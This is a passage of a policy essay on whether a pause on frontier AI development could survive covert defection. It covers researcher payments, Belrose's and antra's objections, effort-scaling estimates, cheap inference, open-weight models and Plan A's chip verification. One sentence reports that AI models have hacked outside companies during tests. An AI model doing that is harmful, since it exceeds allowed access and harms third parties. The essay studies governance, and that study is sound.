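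AI researchers have done nothing comparable, and their work has been legal. Still, charging developers, perhaps through the same levy on existing models, would be fairer than charging taxpayers. Excluding people who are already rich would also look fair, but many of the people with the most dangerous knowledge are rich. The best argument for paying researchers is practical. For $750 million a year, about 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue, the payments might keep most of 500 key people out of covert projects. Spreading the money more widely would make it easier to defend politically but, as the Energy Department's programme showed, less likely to reach the right people.

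### Forbidden work in a permitted laboratory

Paying for permitted research can also keep a dangerous organisation going. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told American auditors that the Energy Department's money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. In 2008 Congress learned that some institutes receiving American aid were also working on Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant, which the United States suspected of being cover for a weapons programme. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought supporting the institutes had probably undone any good the Moscow centre did. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, replied that Russia's institutes posed little threat compared with the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea.

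Individual projects can have two uses as well. American reviewers rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. AI safety research would raise harder cases. One reader of *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that many methods for making models safer also make them more capable.

Auditing permitted work would catch some abuses, but a researcher's employer also affects how easily she could break the pause. A researcher who joins a hospital or university to work on medical AI has no frontier cluster to misuse, whereas one who moves to the safety team at her old company still works around the same chips and colleagues. Some safety research needs large models and has to stay at the frontier developers. For other researchers, the government could offer the best pay for jobs outside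 those companies, and make the jobs full-time to leave less time for prohibited work.

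## How much defection could a pause survive?

Some people will probably continue the banned work whatever the penalties and rewards. A pause can survive this if their work is slow enough that nobody builds dangerous AI before researchers know how to make it safe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think learning how to do so could take decades of research, which would give even a small amount of secret work a long time to add up.

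### Two arguments that a pause would fail

Belrose's essay *AI pause will likely backfire* assumes that a realistic pause would leave out some countries. The least cautious researchers would move there or work remotely on computers abroad. Researchers who obeyed the law would have to test their safety ideas on old models. Chips would keep improving, and Belrose expected the computing power that a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years, a 16-fold increase in a decade. If the pause then ended suddenly, developers could immediately train much more powerful models, with little time to notice and fix problems.

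A global pause would leave researchers nowhere to go, but Belrose also opposes that, because institutions strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent world tyranny. Governments would therefore have to weigh the research that escapes weak enforcement against the threat that strong enforcement poses to freedom. How bad this dilemma is depends on how much secret research a pause can tolerate. If it can tolerate a tenth of the research effort that preceded it, governments can leave most small groups alone, but if it can tolerate only a thousandth, they would have to watch nearly everyone with the right skills.

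Part of the essay is out of date. Belrose wrote in 2023 that researchers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so they would learn little from studying models at that level. Models have since hacked outside companies during tests, which suggests that researchers could learn a lot from current models.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from August 2026, reports a conversation with antra, an alignment researcher and a main contributor at Anima Labs. antra is "pretty sure" that no ban on training new AI systems could last more than three or four years without defection, and "likely less". antra's main reason is that AI is useful even in secret. A country gains little from a nuclear weapon that nobody knows about, but anyone with a secret AI system can use it every day. antra also expects that politics would make a pause almost impossible to lift, and that people who foresaw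 this would see no point in waiting.

A ban on large-scale training might also draw new people into the field. antra argues that few people look for much more efficient methods today because they expect the big laboratories to win. If the big laboratories had to stop, others would see a chance. They would still need billions of dollars and many megawatts of power, but antra thinks they could hide both.

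Readers of the post disagreed. One replied that nobody can hide a multi-gigawatt data centre. Another said that companies already have good reason to look for efficient methods, so a ban on scale wouldn't suddenly make those methods more profitable. A third guessed that officials could track about 100 times as much computing as they would miss.

antra gives no calculation for the three or four years, and the post describes the conversation as "not especially rigorous". antra also sees value in some futures where humans have lost power to AI, and so has less reason than most people to want a delay. Still, the point about secret use fits the historical cases, in which the foam makers and Volkswagen kept going for years because they profited without publicity. But a ban that someone breaks within four years hasn't necessarily failed. That depends on how much the violators can achieve.

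### What a tenth or a hundredth of the effort could do

Scher speculates that criminalisation would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That estimate depends on credible enforcement of an international agreement, and the draft agreement doesn't specify penalties in detail. A national law that researchers could escape by moving would presumably reduce effort less.

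Let E be the share of effort that continues, and suppose the speed of progress is proportional to E^k. Progress that used to take a year then takes 1/E^k years. If k is 1, progress is proportional to effort, so it takes 10 years at 10% of the effort and 100 years at 1%. If k is ½, progress is proportional to the square root of effort, so it takes about 3 years at 10% and 10 years at 1%. The square root might be more realistic if researchers often duplicate each other's work, because losing some of them would then slow progress less.

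Suppose dangerous AI is two years away when the pause begins. By the same formula, the pause can keep it from arriving for T years only if E^k is at most 2/T.

| Length of pause | Effort that could continue, if progress is proportional to effort | Effort that could continue, if progress follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 50% | 25% |
| 10 years | 20% | 4% |
| 20 years | 10% | 1% |
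| 30 years | 7% | 0.4% |

Secret research would have to continue at a quarter or more of the former effort to produce dangerous AI within antra's four years. That seems unlikely under a well-enforced global ban, but quite possible under a ban that left out China. A 30-year pause could survive much less defection. If progress follows the square root of effort, even the low end of Scher's range would be enough to produce dangerous AI before the pause ended.

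How far away dangerous AI is when the pause begins matters as much as the exponent. If it were one year away rather than two, a ten-year pause could tolerate only 10% or 1% of the effort, depending on the exponent, instead of 20% or 4%. Waiting until the danger is obvious to start a pause would therefore make defection harder to survive.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats everyone who continues the research as one team, but in practice they would be hiding from each other as well as from the police. Suppose 10% of the effort continues, split equally among ten groups that share nothing. Each group has 1% of the original effort, so it would need 10 to 100 years to make as much progress as the whole field made in one year before the pause. A single team with the full 10% would need 3 to 10 years. Violators would undo much of this extra delay if they published their results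 anonymously.

It also leaves out AI systems that do research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. Half a percent of them would be nearly 10 million, far more than the number of human researchers in the field. Most of these agents would be poor researchers, and they would compete for chips with their own experiments. AI researchers also used agents before the pause, so the effect depends on how much more violators come to rely on them. If better agents made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, 1% of the people would do 10% of the former work.

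Hidden chips would help violators in a similar way. Stewart also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, equivalent to nearly 100,000 H100s at the 2025 price. Scher's figure is for effort as a whole, so it might be too low if people had stockpiled chips before the pause.

Researchers also differ in ability. Suppose that the best tenth of them produce half of all progress. If 1% of researchers keep working, they would produce 5% as much progress as before the pause if all of them came from that tenth, but only about 0.6% if none did. Which researchers stop could therefore matter more than how many, which supports spending heavily on the few hundred with the most valuable skills.

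### Cheaper AI and open models

A limit set at the start of a pause becomes less effective as AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a secret project that could afford 1,000 agents this year could afford 13,000 equally good ones next year.

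This is the cost of running models, though, not of training them. Much of the fall also comes from companies releasing new models. The science test became cheaper because OpenAI trained a newer model that did just as well for less, and a pause might forbid training such a model. The decline slows with time. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

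Other measures vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, but that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models generate much more text per task. A covert project needs its agents to complete tasks, so the 13-fold figure probably exaggerates how quickly those agents would get cheaper.

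For a compute threshold, the compute needed for training matters more. At the threefold yearly gain discussed earlier, a limit would be about ten times too high after two years. If a pause also stopped 90% of research effort, the limit would not need a tenfold cut for about 21 years if progress is proportional to effort, or 7 years if it is proportional to the square root of effort. Better chips would shorten both periods. Restricting research therefore protects the compute threshold, even if some research continues.

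Ordinary computers are not yet a serious alternative to hidden data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5% to 10% of all those in the world. If training became three times more efficient each year, that share would fall to between 0.02% and 0.04% after five years. If only 10% of research effort continued during a pause, and the rate of progress scaled with the square root of effort, the share would still be about 1% to 2%, and it would be hard to recruit that many devices secretly.

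Violators wouldn't have to start from nothing, because many developers publish their models' weights. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap is larger in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model matched the closed models of half a year earlier. Companies also have unreleased models better than anything they sell.

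A three-month gap would take longer to close during a pause. At 10% of the former effort, violators would need 9 months to 2.5 years to make three months' progress, and at 1% they would need 2.5 to 25 years. But no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Some open models run on home computers, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best of them that fit on one consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

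If the American bill's precursor clause covered such models, many people could become criminals just by keeping a file. Enforcing that would be hopeless and would waste inspectors' time. A government could instead discourage further releases before a pause begins, since each one could give violators a more capable model to start from.

### What Plan A says about secret projects

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown". Companies would keep training better models, up to a ceiling that the two governments would set and raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments would pause development when AI systems reached about the level of top human experts,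 and use those systems to work on alignment.

The two countries would trace chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips and assume that a rival secretly trains military AI on the rest. They calculate that this project would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The simple formula gives a similar answer. With 1.5% of the effort, progress that takes two years at full effort would take about 16 years if progress is proportional to the square root of effort, and 133 years if it is proportional to effort itself.

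*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a lower estimate of about 0.5% of the world's computing for a competent covert Chinese project. The co-author still puts the risk at about 20% that a secret project overtakes the official ones or gets close enough to force them to respond. The AI Futures Project gives the Chinese project in the scenario a less than 10% chance of success and concludes that it wouldn't be worth attempting.

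A reader objected to that conclusion, arguing that China might sign the deal and cheat even if it expected its secret project to fail, because the deal would slow America down. Similarly, a firm that was already behind might support a pause to hold back the leaders, and run a small project of its own in case it worked. The penalty would therefore have to deter cheating by firms that benefit from the pause anyway.

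These estimates are for governments, which can hide more than companies can. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with legal projects. A private group would probably have much less than 0.5% of the world's computing power, unless a state helped it.

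Unlike a full pause, Plan A lets legal research continue, so secret projects can steal from it. The co-author estimates that 38% of total progress would leak in a usable form if companies published nearly all their training methods, and 7% under the strictest secrecy. A full pause would produce fewer new methods to steal. But a small secret project might lead the world if everyone else has stopped, which it can't easily do while legal developers keep improving. Defectors could therefore progress more slowly under a full pause but have more to gain.

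The co-author considers an open collapse more likely than a successful secret project, and cites a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. If the risk stayed constant, only one such deal in eight would last 30 years. This suggests that visible violations could do more damage than their share of research would indicate. A hidden group with 1% of the former effort might achieve little for decades, but if one well-known firm resumed training and went unpunished, all its rivals could decide to resume too.

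### Would a slower but less careful field be safer?

People who break the law to do research are unlikely to be typical researchers. They may care less about risk, and they can't warn others about an accident or ask outside experts to check their work. Fear of discovery could also make them hurry. But some might break the law because they think AI is dangerous and trust only themselves to build it. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that didn't know their rivals' capabilities tended to be more careful, so secrecy might reduce the risk a little.

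Suppose that without a pause, superintelligence would arrive soon and carry a 20% risk of disaster. Suppose also that the risk would be 50% if a secret project built it first, but 10% if the pause held and safety methods improved. If q is the chance that a secret project gets there first, the total risk with a pause is 0.5q + 0.1(1 − q), which is below 20% as long as q is below 25%. If q is 20%, the Plan A co-author's figure, the total risk is 18%, slightly lower than without a pause.

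The result depends heavily on how much safety research achieves. If research reduced the eventual risk only to 15%, the pause would make people safer only if q were below about 14%, so a 20% chance of a secret project winning would make the pause more dangerous than no pause. If research achieved nothing, any chance of a less careful project winning would increase the risk, although people would still have gained some years.

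Belrose doubts that safety research would achieve much without new models to test. One reader of the conversation with antra answers that this depends on whether methods that work on one model also work on the next. If they do, researchers could use a pause to work out which methods are reliable. Otherwise, superintelligence would be extremely dangerous with or without a pause.

antra raises a further problem, which is that the violators would have to adopt the new safety methods too, and nobody could make them. The methods would have to be cheap and convincing enough for people outside the law to want them. Publishing safety research openly would help, even if other AI research stayed secret, but officials would have to hold back methods that also make models much more capable.

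The Plan A co-author thinks a badly run slowdown could be worse than none. It could use up the political will for a better one, lose the leaders' advantage over less careful rivals, or leave the world with many more chips for a race afterwards. The co-author nevertheless guesses the chance of a great future is 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year limit on computing, and 95% if everyone carries out Plan A well. These are one advocate's guesses, but they imply that even a crude pause would probably be better than none.

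Plan A would deal with the extra chips by building America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither country could easily defend its centres so close to its rival, so each would destroy its own rather than let the other seize them. Both would then go back to a smaller, agreed stock of chips. Companies that had paid for the data centres might prefer to lift the pause gradually.
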